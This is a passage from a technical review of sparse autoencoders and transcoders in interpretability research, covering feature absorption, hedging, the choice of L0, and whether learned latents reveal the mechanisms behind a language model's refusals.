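Even in that regime, Tang and colleagues prove that an autoencoder can have zero error without recovering any true feature. For example, let m and s be orthogonal, unit-length features that are never active together, and let two latents have encoder directions 2m + s and m + 2s. An input m gives them activations of 2 and 1, while an input s gives 1 and 2. A decoder with columns (2m − s)/3 and (2s − m)/3 reproduces both inputs, although neither column is a true feature and both latents are active for each input. Tang and colleagues'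 basic loss contains only the reconstruction error, so it can't exclude this solution. An L1 penalty would exclude it, because with atoms of length 1 the activations for each input sum to 2.24, compared with 1 for the true features.

Dorrell cites Tang and colleagues as showing that only the true features minimise the approximate loss, but this result contradicts that claim. Tang and colleagues also prove that nested concepts can create local minima with absorption. Their remedy is to fix some of the learned features to known directions. This improved recovery in their tests, but it is less useful for finding a mechanism that nobody has identified yet.

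### The right direction and the right inputs

These theorems are mainly about feature directions. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows that recovering a feature's direction doesn't imply recovering the inputs on which it is active, or the reverse. In the nested example, the vocabulary latent has the right direction but fires on the wrong inputs, while the intent latent fires on the right inputs but has the wrong direction.

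The paper proves that the two kinds of recovery coincide under certain structural conditions. One is that a single feature dominates the inputs on which a latent fires. Another is that the learned directions form a regular simplex, all equally far apart like the corners of a tetrahedron. Two of the positive theorems assume extreme sparsity, which guarantees the first condition almost by definition, since hardly any input contains more than one feature. Common words and the concepts they usually express don't meet that condition.

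The paper also traces absorption to the order in which latents learn parts of the data, because each latent changes the residual left for the others. In the nested example, if a latent first learns the direction m + s, no residual remains on the harmful prompts, so the next latent learns vocabulary from the harmless prompts alone. If a latent first learns s on all 130 prompts, the residual on the harmful ones is m, which the next latent can learn. Runs with different random starting points may therefore end with different dictionaries. By Dorrell's condition, the outcome with separate latents for s and m is not stable under an L1 penalty, but training that stops early or uses another objective might still produce it.

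Researchers who check a latent need to know whether they are testing for the right direction or for activation on the right prompts. In the nested example, someone who compares atoms with the true directions would accept the vocabulary latent and reject the intent latent. Someone who checks which prompts activate each latent would do the opposite.

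## What happens when the autoencoder has too few latents or may use too few at once?

Until now, the autoencoder has had a latent for every feature and could activate as many as an input required. Real autoencoders probably lack both properties. Training budgets limit the number of latents, and TopK training also fixes how many may fire at once. If either number is too small, some active features have no latent of their own, and other latents can reduce the squared error by reconstructing part of those features, which is called hedging.

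### One latent for two features

Suppose that violent vocabulary (s) occurs alone on 20 per cent of inputs and together with harmful intent (m) on another 20 per cent. The remaining inputs contain neither. The two features are orthogonal and have strength 1, and the autoencoder has only one latent. Its atom has length 1 and lies at an angle θ from s towards m, and the latent reconstructs each input by projecting it onto this atom. The squared error is sin²θ when s occurs alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both occur, so the average error is

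0.2 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

If the atom is s, the latent reconstructs s perfectly but misses m, which gives an average error of 0.2. The error is lowest when the atom tilts from s toward m by an angle θ with tan 2θ = 2, or about 32 degrees. This atom is 0.85s + 0.53m, and its average error is 0.076. A small tilt always lowers the average error, because a tilt of t radians adds only about t² to the error when s is alone but removes about 2t when both features are present.

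The same thing happens in regression when an analyst omits a cause and the omitted cause's effect shows up in the coefficients of correlated variables. Suppose the latent's activation were 1 when s is present and 0 otherwise. The best decoder vector would be the average of the inputs that contain s, which is s + 0.5m. The 0.5 is the coefficient from a regression of m on s, Cov(s, m)/Var(s) = 0.12/0.24. But an autoencoder also learns the predictor, which is the latent's activation. If the latent responds to m as well as s, it fires more strongly when both are present (1.38 instead of 0.85). This lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.076 and turns the decoder vector a little further towards m.

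The latent fires exactly when violent vocabulary is present, so a researcher would probably label it "violent vocabulary". But steering with it could still cause refusals because its atom contains m.

### Narrow autoencoders

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with a single latent on two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. The more common feature, which corresponds to s here, was active on a quarter of the inputs. They varied how often the other feature, m, was active with and without s.

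| Relation between the features | Probability of m with s | Probability of m without s | Difference | m in the learned latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Nested | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive, or none with a strong L1 penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

The mixing has the same sign as the difference between the two probabilities. The decoder's constant offset works like the intercept of a regression and can supply the amount of m that is present without s, so the latent only has to add or subtract the difference. In the independent case, the offset contained m with a strength of 0.2, and the latent contained only s. In the nested case, the latent's cosine with m was about a quarter of its cosine with s, close to the ratio of 0.24 that the calculation above gives for these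 probabilities.

A stronger L1 penalty removes the mixing only for positively correlated features. With such features, a latent that contains some m also fires when m occurs alone, so mixing makes the code less sparse. When the L1 coefficient was 0.1 instead of 0.001, the latent learned s correctly. For nested features, m never occurs alone, so including some m in the latent causes no extra firing. A negative component of m causes none either. In the one-latent example above, a penalty with λ = 0.1 turns the best atom by only about a quarter of a degree, and in the wrong direction.

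When Chanin and colleagues added a second latent, the autoencoder learned both features perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with the weak penalty, so the shortage of latents had caused the mixing. For nested features, a second latent leads to absorption instead, so widening an autoencoder tends to reduce hedging but increase absorption.

To look for hedging in a language model, they trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and made two versions of each. They added 64 latents to one version and continued training both on the same text. If the old atoms had contained components of features that now had their own latents, those components should disappear. They measured hedging by how much the old atoms differed between the two versions in the directions of the new atoms, beyond what 64 random directions would give. They compared atoms rather than encoder weights because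 a new latent that absorbs part of an old one changes the old latent's encoder but not its atom.

They found hedging at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and far more of it at 4,096 and below. Part of this decline as width increases may come from the measure, which averages over all the old atoms. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but one of 65,536 by only a thousandth. The result is therefore better evidence that hedging persists in wide autoencoders than of how fast it declines with width.

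In one case, a single added latent came to fire on code that loads style sheets into web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. This fits the one-latent calculation, since the old latent had apparently included part of a more specific feature that often occurred with its own.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to reduce the hedging that narrow inner dictionaries cause in Matryoshka autoencoders by giving the inner reconstructions less weight in the loss. For nested features, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel. In artificial data with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. When the specific features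 differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them. Even with the best compromise weight, the general latent contained some of the most common specific feature, and the latent for the rarest specific feature absorbed part of the general one.

### Too few active latents

An autoencoder with a latent for every feature will also hedge if it can't activate enough latents at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five orthogonal features, each active on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number of features active per input) was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were independent of one another. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so the limit needn't be a whole number.

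With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, it learned mixtures of them, even though training started from the correct dictionary. The latents for the other four features each acquired some of the shared feature but none of one another. When the correlations were −0.4, these latents acquired a negative amount of the shared feature, and without correlation they stayed unmixed. The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and with the gap between the L0 and its true value. With an L0 below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

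Their larger model had 50 orthogonal features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was also 11, it learned the features exactly. When its L0 was 5, every latent was affected, especially those for the most common features. Under the same five-latent limit, the true dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the wrong dictionary that training had produced.

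Part of this gap may come from an offset rather than from mixing. The true dictionary had no offset, while the trained autoencoder could learn one that supplied the average amount of the features left out. But by a rough calculation, adding an offset would lower the true dictionary's error only to about 4.3, so most of the autoencoder's advantage must come from its wrong directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error when the L0 is too low. They assumed a TopK autoencoder with the same weights in its encoder and decoder, no offsets, and orthogonal features of length 1. Consider the inputs on which latent i fires while feature j is active but its latent misses the top k. The strengths of the two features are aᵢ and aⱼ. If atom i tilts by a small amount ε towards feature j, the squared error in the plane of the two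 features changes from aⱼ² to

(aⱼ − εaᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

For small ε, this is a reduction of about 2εaᵢaⱼ. On all other inputs, the error either doesn't change or rises in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt lowers the average error. Therefore, if some inputs have more than k active features, training moves away from the true dictionary even if it starts there.

This proof doesn't fully match the experiments. It implies that any two features that sometimes occur together mix positively, because aᵢ and aⱼ are both positive. But the trained autoencoders didn't mix uncorrelated features, and they mixed negatively correlated features with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the sign reverses for negatively correlated features, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The offset, which the theorem excludes, probably explains the mismatch. As in the one-latent experiments,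 an offset can supply the usual amount of an omitted feature, so that the latents represent departures from that amount. The theorem establishes that a low L0 creates pressure to mix features, but the evidence for which features mix, and with which sign, comes from the experiments.

Negative mixing could produce odd latents in a language model, where most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with this latent would also push the activation against the Harry Potter direction, and the opposite of a feature may have no meaning in the model. They suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering with latents often works poorly, but they didn't test this.

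### Too many active latents

An L0 that is too high also gives wrong latents, but for a different reason. With spare active latents, many dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, as *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* explains, so minimizing the squared error need not select the true one. The latents then mix features without the systematic pattern that correlations produce at a low L0. In the model with 50 features, an autoencoder with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly. In a model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, an L0 of 6 slightly damaged some latents and an L0 of 8 ruined most of them. The damage began with rare features, whereas at a low L0 it begins with common ones.

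How training reaches its final L0 also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two autoencoders on the 50-feature data for 30,000 steps, gradually moving the L0 to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000. The autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 learned the true features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. They conclude that training at a low L0 leads to a local minimum that is hard to leave. Since the L0 was correct for only the last 5,000 steps, longer training might have corrected more of them. Still, someone who doesn't know the correct L0 would do better to start too high and lower it.

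Another option is to add two reconstruction losses, one with a low L0 and one with a high L0. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports that this recovered all 20 features with L0 values of 4 and 8, but only when the loss with the higher L0 had 20 times the weight. Equal weights still produced clear hedging. The method therefore requires choosing three numbers instead of one, although the two L0 values only have to lie on either side of the true one.

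### Why plots of sparsity against reconstruction can mislead

Papers that introduce a new kind of autoencoder usually plot its reconstruction error against its L0 and compare the curve with the curves of earlier kinds. According to *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, this practice assumes that a lower error at the same L0 means a better autoencoder, and that all reasonably low L0s are equally valid.

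The model with 50 features contradicts both assumptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted the error of the true dictionary at a range of L0 values, along with the error of autoencoders trained at each value. At an L0 of 11 the two errors matched, because training had found the true dictionary. At every lower value the trained autoencoders had a lower error, even at an L0 of 1, where their latents had almost no relation to the true features. Researchers using such a plot could therefore reject a training method that always found the true features.

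The ranking can go wrong in more realistic data too. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, nested features and a true L0 of 34. They trained several kinds of autoencoder with only 4,096 latents. The matching pursuit autoencoder reconstructed the data best but had poor latents, while the Matryoshka autoencoder had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. When they strengthened the correlations between features, most autoencoders explained more of the variance, but their latents detected the true features slightly less well. Hedging would have this effect, because correlated features are easier to cover with a shared latent.

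Hedging causes only some of the disagreement. When they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its latents matched the true features less well. They attribute this to the method's flexible encoder, which can use accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

Reconstruction error is still useful. An autoencoder with a large error must be missing something, and in the 50-feature model the error was a fair guide once the L0 was right. But if two autoencoders have the same low L0, one may have a smaller error only because it is better at hedging.

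### Choosing L0 by the cosines between atoms

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the true features. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms in the dictionary and look for the L0 at which this average is lowest. If the true features are orthogonal and atoms i and j have both acquired some of the same third feature, in amounts γᵢ and γⱼ, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ instead of zero. A common feature that has mixed into many latents therefore raises the average.

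In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the features had only 40 dimensions and could no longer all be orthogonal. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active at once on average. The right L0 therefore depends on the autoencoder's width as well as the data. Even at an L0 of about 7.6, the narrow autoencoder's latents were mixtures, because it lacked latents for the other 25 features.

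They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. As an independent check, they used sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise labelled categories from a handful of latents. In Llama, the average cosine had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0, with the minimum somewhere in that range, and rose sharply at lower values. In both models, the sharp rise began as L0 decreased below about 200, which was also where sparse probing worked best. In layer 12 of Gemma, the corresponding value was similar for BatchTopK and somewhat higher, 250 to 300, for JumpReLU. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse.

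The agreement with sparse probing is encouraging, but the best probing results in Gemma matched the bend rather than the minimum, which the artificial data had supported choosing. Sparse probing also tests whether latents fire on the right inputs, so it gives only indirect evidence about their directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the criterion mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, and as one signal among several. Using the criterion also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a series of autoencoders. A version that adjusts the L0 during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

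A language model may have no single true L0 that the criterion could be used to find. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, which suggests that 750 was too low for some and too high for others. An L0 of 200 would also exceed the limit on how many active latents an encoder can identify. By Wainwright's formula, with 32,768 random atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, an L1 code should usually select exactly the right latents only when about 106 or fewer are active. An L0 high enough to prevent hedging may therefore be too high for the right latents to fire on every input.

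High cosines can have causes other than hedging. A language model may store related concepts in similar directions, or represent a continuous quantity along a curve that many latents cover piece by piece. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such latents in Google DeepMind's public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. Most atoms were closer to their nearest neighbour than random directions would be, but in some of the autoencoders only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared the latents that best detect words beginning with "a" or with particular pairs of letters such as "ac". Their median cosine was 0.144 in an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active, and 0.008 in one with 131,072 latents, 128 of them active. This fits the idea that a shared "starts with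 a" component disappears with more capacity, but the two autoencoders differ in both width and L0, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

Conversely, a low average cosine doesn't rule out a mixture. The criterion detects a feature that has leaked into several latents. If one latent has the atom 0.85s + 0.53m and no other latent contains either feature, that atom can be orthogonal to all the others, and the average cosine will be as low as for the true dictionary.

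## If the autoencoder finds a true feature, is that feature the mechanism?

If none of the errors in the previous sections occurs, the dictionary has separate atoms for harmful intent (m) and violent vocabulary (s), and each latent fires on exactly the right prompts. The autoencoder has then found two features that the language model represents. We still can't tell from it which of them causes refusals, because refusals play no part in the autoencoder's training.

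### One dictionary, two models

For a given dictionary and encoder, the training loss is an average over activation vectors, so it depends only on the distribution of those vectors. The activations at a layer depend on the text and the earlier layers, but not on what later layers do with them. If two language models share their early layers and differ in their later ones, the same texts produce the same activations in the shared layers, so any given dictionary and encoder have the same loss for both models.

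The later layers can still read different directions. Suppose one model refuses whenever the activation has a component above 0.5 along m, and the other refuses whenever it has a component above 0.5 along s. Of the 1,000 prompts in the running example, the first model refuses the 100 with harmful intent, and the second refuses the 120 with violent words. If a researcher trains an autoencoder on each model, with the same initialization and the same data, the two dictionaries will be identical. But the latent for m is the mechanism for refusal in the first model and a proxy in the second. The researcher can't tell which model they have from the atoms, the codes or the reconstruction error.

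*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety lab Apollo Research, makes the same distinction between features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, and features of the model, which its computations use. In one of its examples, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents learns one for each combination, because activating one latent per input is sparser than activating one for colour and another for shape. It would learn the same four latents if later layers responded to each combination instead of to colour and shape separately.

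In another example, ten neurons together approximate x². The next layer uses only one direction, a weighted sum of the ten, but the activations also vary in other directions as x changes. The x² direction doesn't stand out in the activations, so an autoencoder would probably miss it. The post presents this as a thought experiment and says it would be easy to test.

### Do networks keep only what they use?

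One could object that such pairs of models are artificial, because training adjusts early and late layers together. If no later layer reads a direction, writing to it uses limited space without reducing the loss. The small network that Elhage and colleagues trained dropped its least important features when it couldn't store them all. So most of the strongest directions in a trained model's activations might be ones it uses.

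There is some evidence that latents are a better guide to what a model uses than variance alone. Braun and colleagues cite an experiment by Cunningham and colleagues in which edits along the directions of latents changed a language model's output more than edits along principal components, the directions of greatest variance.

But activations also contain information that training didn't put there. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that a linear classifier could read a simple input feature from a late layer of an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. And even if the model uses every feature it represents, refusals might not depend on s, because the model might use s only to choose words for the reply.

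The size of a feature in a network's representation need not reflect how much the network uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small networks with 32 binary inputs. Each network had to report two independent features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and read both from the second-to-last layer in the same way, with a linear classifier. Yet the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5 per cent.

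Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since it narrowed but did not close when the networks learned the hard feature first. The rest seems to arise because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spread it over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. Some of that is arithmetic, since the variance of a feature of fixed strength is proportional to 0.25 if it is present half the time and 0.09 if it is present a tenth of the time.

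The bias has exceptions. Image networks with skip connections represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour is easier to learn, and a certain combination of training settings slightly favoured hard features. All these networks were small and learned artificial tasks, so the size of the effect in language models is uncertain. But the experiments show that features with equal roles in the output need not take up equal space in the activations.

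They also edited the activations along each feature's direction. This flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other, unless the edit was extremely large. Much smaller edits were enough to flip the answer for the hard feature. This is expected if both features move the output equally, because the later layer must then give more weight to the weaker signal. The output can therefore be most sensitive to a small feature.

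### What the loss weighs instead

The L1 loss ignores features below a certain strength. Suppose that a feature occurs with strength a, that it has its own atom, and that this atom is orthogonal to everything else in the activation. If its latent has activation z, the feature contributes

½(a − z)² + λz

to the loss. The minimum is at z = a − λ if a is above λ, and at z = 0 otherwise. An autoencoder with the best possible code never activates a latent for an isolated feature weaker than λ, however common the feature is and however large its effect on the output. (If the squared error has no factor of ½, the threshold is λ/2.)

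Above the threshold, having a latent for the feature reduces the loss from ½a² to λa − ½λ² each time the feature occurs. If it occurs on a fraction f of inputs, the average saving is

½ f (a − λ)²

If there are too few latents, training will therefore tend to use them for common and strong features. With λ = 0.1, representing a feature of strength 0.2 that is present on half of all inputs reduces the loss about 60 times as much as representing a feature of strength 1 that is present on one input in 10,000. The formula doesn't include a feature's effect on the model's output.

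Other penalties change the threshold, but it still doesn't depend on the output. If the penalty is λ for each active latent, as in JumpReLU, activating a latent lowers the loss only if a exceeds √(2λ). A TopK autoencoder has no fixed threshold, but when more than k orthogonal features are present, the best code keeps the k strongest.

In the running example, suppose m has strength 0.08 and later layers multiply it by 50, which raises the refusal score by 4. Let s have strength 1 and a negligible effect on refusal. With λ = 0.1, the autoencoder learns a latent for s but none for m. Because m occurs on 90 of the 120 prompts that activate s, the best atom for the vocabulary latent is about s + 0.06m. Steering with one unit of this atom adds 0.06 × 50 = 3 to the refusal score, compared with 4 for real harmful intent. A researcher would find a latent that fires on violent words and causes refusals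 when strengthened, and would probably conclude that violent words cause refusals.

The threshold also means that two models with the same behaviour can have different dictionaries. In a simple network, one could divide the strength of m by 20 and multiply the weights applied to it by 20. The output would not change, but if m had a strength of 1, it would drop to 0.05 and be too weak to keep its latent.

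### What activations and outputs leave open

The m-reading and s-reading models refuse different prompts among the 40 that contain only one of the two features, so someone who records the refusals can tell the models apart. Researchers often search for latents this way, ranking them by how closely their activations follow a behaviour. Guo and colleagues asked what such records can establish about the effect of an edit. They estimated that effect by attribution, which uses the gradient of the output.

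They proved that activations and outputs generally don't determine the attribution, whatever statistic one computes from them. The result covers correlations, rank tests, differences between group averages and the coefficients of probes. Two prompts are enough to see why. Let their activations be x₁ and x₂, and let v be a direction at right angles to x₁ − x₂. Now replace the output function F(x) by

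F(x) + t v·(x − x₁)

where t is any number. The added term is zero on both prompts, so the records don't change. But steering by an amount ε along v now changes the output by an extra εt, which can have any size and either sign. With more prompts, the same problem arises unless the average edit is a combination of the differences between the observed activations.

If m and s always occurred together with equal strength, for example, we couldn't tell from the records what an edit along m alone would do. The 40 exceptions in the running example add the missing variation, so this proof doesn't apply to m and s there.

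In the evaluation data of Guo and colleagues, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. This is partly because they grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts in a group, and eleven activation vectors can differ in at most ten independent directions. Larger groups would cover more directions, and the result would not apply if the activations varied in every direction. The result also assumes that nothing known about the model rules out the added term. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient directly instead of inferring it from the records.

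### Why a probe and an edit disagree

A probe can turn an association into a prediction. Guo and colleagues regressed the output on a latent's score, which is the projection of the activation on the latent's atom, and multiplied the slope by the average edit. They proved that

probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises when the output is a nonlinear function of the activations. The probe fits one slope across prompts, whereas the gradient measures the model's local response at each prompt. If the activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is its cube, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the local slope is 3 at both. The residual vanishes if the output function is linear or if the activations follow a normal distribution.

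The omitted-variable term arises because other parts of the activation vary with the latent's score, while the edit changes only the latent's own direction. In the running example, regressing refusal on s gave a slope of 0.74. If the refusal score is the component along m, editing s has no effect, so the attribution is zero and the omitted-variable term accounts for the entire 0.74. The same term appears when an edit changes the activations at earlier tokens that the probe doesn't read.

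The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation because ablation makes a larger edit where the latent is more active. If the model is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives the wrong first-order effect. Suppose the activation is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, and the output is the activation squared, divided by 4. The probe predicts that ablation lowers the output by 0.5 on average, while the attribution is −1. The probe happens to be right about the full ablation, which lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the inputs. The attribution is right only about the first small step, because the slope flattens as the activation falls.

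Guo and colleagues therefore compared both predictions with real edits. They used four language models, with one autoencoder for each, and eleven tasks, including recalling capitals, giving antonyms, repeating patterns and simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. The table gives the median ratio of attribution to probe coefficient for steering, and the share of single-latent ablations for which each method predicted the right sign.

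| Model | Attribution relative to probe coefficient | Correct sign from gradients | Correct sign from probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. These probes read only the last token, so they predict no effect for a latent that never fires there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable attribution but a predicted change of almost zero, and almost none of these ever fired at the last token. Probes that averaged over tokens avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

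For small steering steps, the attribution matched the real effect almost exactly in every model. It usually had the right sign even when the step was as large as the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most real effects differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's value. So researchers who steer strongly can't rely on the gradient and have to run the edit to measure its effect.

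In the Turkish-language example from the first section, the gradient closely predicted the effects of ablating both the top-ranked latent and the 23rd. Removing the 23rd latent made the right answer more likely, so the latent must have been suppressing that answer. The example adds little to the evidence in the table, because Guo and colleagues' selection rule allowed only cases in which attribution did better.

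### Choosing latents by attribution

These results suggest selecting latents by attribution instead of association. Guo and colleagues compared the two on 28 combinations of model and task, using candidates that FDFI, a measure of statistical importance, had already selected. For a step as large as the latent's highest activation, attribution ranked the latent with the largest real effect first in 16 combinations, FDFI in 3, and the probe coefficient in 1.

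They also chose sets of up to ten latents and ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination. Their average effects were also larger than those of sets chosen by FDFI in three of the four models, but not in Gemma-2-2B. Attribution should do well on this test because it estimates almost the same quantity that the test measures, but the results also show that its advantage carries over to prompts not used in the selection.

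In the running example, attribution would pick m over s if the dictionary contained both. If the refusal score is the component along m, a unit step has an attribution of 1 along m, 0 along s, and 0.71 along the composite c = (m + s)/√2. If the dictionary contains c and s but not m, attribution selects c, and the score of 0.71 doesn't show that half of c is irrelevant to refusals. Attribution measures a latent's effect, but it can't supply a direction missing from the dictionary.

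Attribution can also miss a real mechanism. If the model is almost certain to refuse, a small change in m hardly affects the probability of refusal, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing m completely would prevent the refusal. Averaging over prompts can hide effects that differ between prompts.

Such differences are common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and compared how this changed the model's scores for each possible next token. Few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction. The effects varied most for latents associated with operations such as copying, where the right output depends on the word to be copied. Removing such a latent could damage copying every time, even if the latent's average attribution for any particular word were near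 zero. To find such a latent, a researcher would have to measure success at copying instead of the probability of one answer.

### Training on the model's output

In end-to-end training, the loss rewards the autoencoder from the start for preserving the model's predictions. At the same L0, Braun and colleagues' end-to-end autoencoders increased the model's prediction error less than 45 per cent as much as ordinary ones did, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

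A simplified calculation shows how this changes the amplitude threshold. Suppose that later layers multiply a feature by g, and that the loss includes half the squared error in the result. The feature then contributes ½g²(a − z)² + λz to the loss, so its latent becomes active when a exceeds λ/g² instead of λ. With λ = 0.1 and g = 50, the threshold falls to 0.00004, far below m's earlier strength of 0.08, so m gets the latent it lacked under the reconstruction loss. A strong feature loses its latent if its effect on the output is small enough.

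But it measures the effect on the output as a whole. If the model's refusals depend on m and its wording depends on s, the dictionary needs both, and the researcher still has to find out which one affects refusals. Features that matter only on unusual prompts also add little to this measure if such prompts are rare in the training text.

End-to-end training can help even with some features that always occur together. Suppose m and s always occur together with strength 1 and the model uses only m. An atom along m reproduces the output with an activation of 1, while the composite c needs 1.41, so the L1 penalty selects m. Training can separate m from s here because it runs the model on a reconstruction that contains m without s, which never occurs in the data, and uses the resulting output. But if the model uses m for refusals and s for wording, c reproduces both effects with an activation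 of 1.41, while separate atoms need a total of 2, so training selects c. In either case, the encoder may compute the latent's activation from m, s or a mixture, since all three are equally good signals on the training data.

Matching the output also does not fully determine the atoms. Braun and colleagues found that end-to-end autoencoders with different random starting points learned quite different features, so many dictionaries must give nearly the same output. Adding the activations of later layers to the loss made the features similar from run to run, but it again rewards the autoencoder for reproducing activations that may have no effect on the output.

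### Transcoders

A transcoder takes the input to one of the model's MLPs, the blocks of neurons within each layer, and predicts the MLP's output through a sparse code. It approximates a step of the computation, whereas an ordinary autoencoder only reconstructs the activations before or after that step. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

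If an MLP computes its output from m, a transcoder that reads s makes errors on the 40 prompts that contain only one of the features. A transcoder can therefore show whether the MLP uses m or s, which an autoencoder can't do. But the transcoder's loss measures how well it reconstructs the MLP's output, and some of that output may not affect the final answer. If m and s always occurred together, the transcoder could read either one without error.

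A transcoder can also give the right output by the wrong method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. With varied data, they learned the correct latents, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each number. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear 5 per cent of the time. The transcoder learned an extra latent for this input, although the original layer processes it like any other. Using this one latent instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, so repeating the input leads the transcoder to learn a false mechanism.

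Olah's partial remedy is to train the transcoder to match the original layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. The loss then also penalises differences in how the two respond to small changes in each input. This removed the false latent in the toy model, though some of the remaining latents were slightly rotated. It should also help with features that always occur together, because a layer that reads only m has a derivative of zero along s. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where superposition adds small, irrelevant terms to the derivatives.

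Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to all later layers, can also hide intermediate steps in a computation. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* tests them on a two-layer network that takes four inputs and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. The transcoder reproduced every output without activating any latents in its second layer. Its eight working latents, all in the first layer, amounted to a table of cases. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network computes its answer in one step, but removing the second layer's neuron destroys that answer.

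The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because letting an active latent write to another layer adds much less to the penalty than activating a new one. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while transcoders confined to single layers showed no such pattern. This difference is consistent with the shortcut, but it is only indirect evidence because nobody knows the true computation in GPT-2.

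### Distillation guided by attribution

Another approach keeps reconstruction as the training loss and uses attribution to choose which latents to keep. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied each latent's activation by the gradient of the model's next-token loss along its atom, and kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90 per cent of the total attribution. They then froze the encoder directions of these latents, reset everything else and trained again. After seven rounds, 197 latents appeared in both of the last two sets. New autoencoders built around these 197 did better on several benchmark measures.

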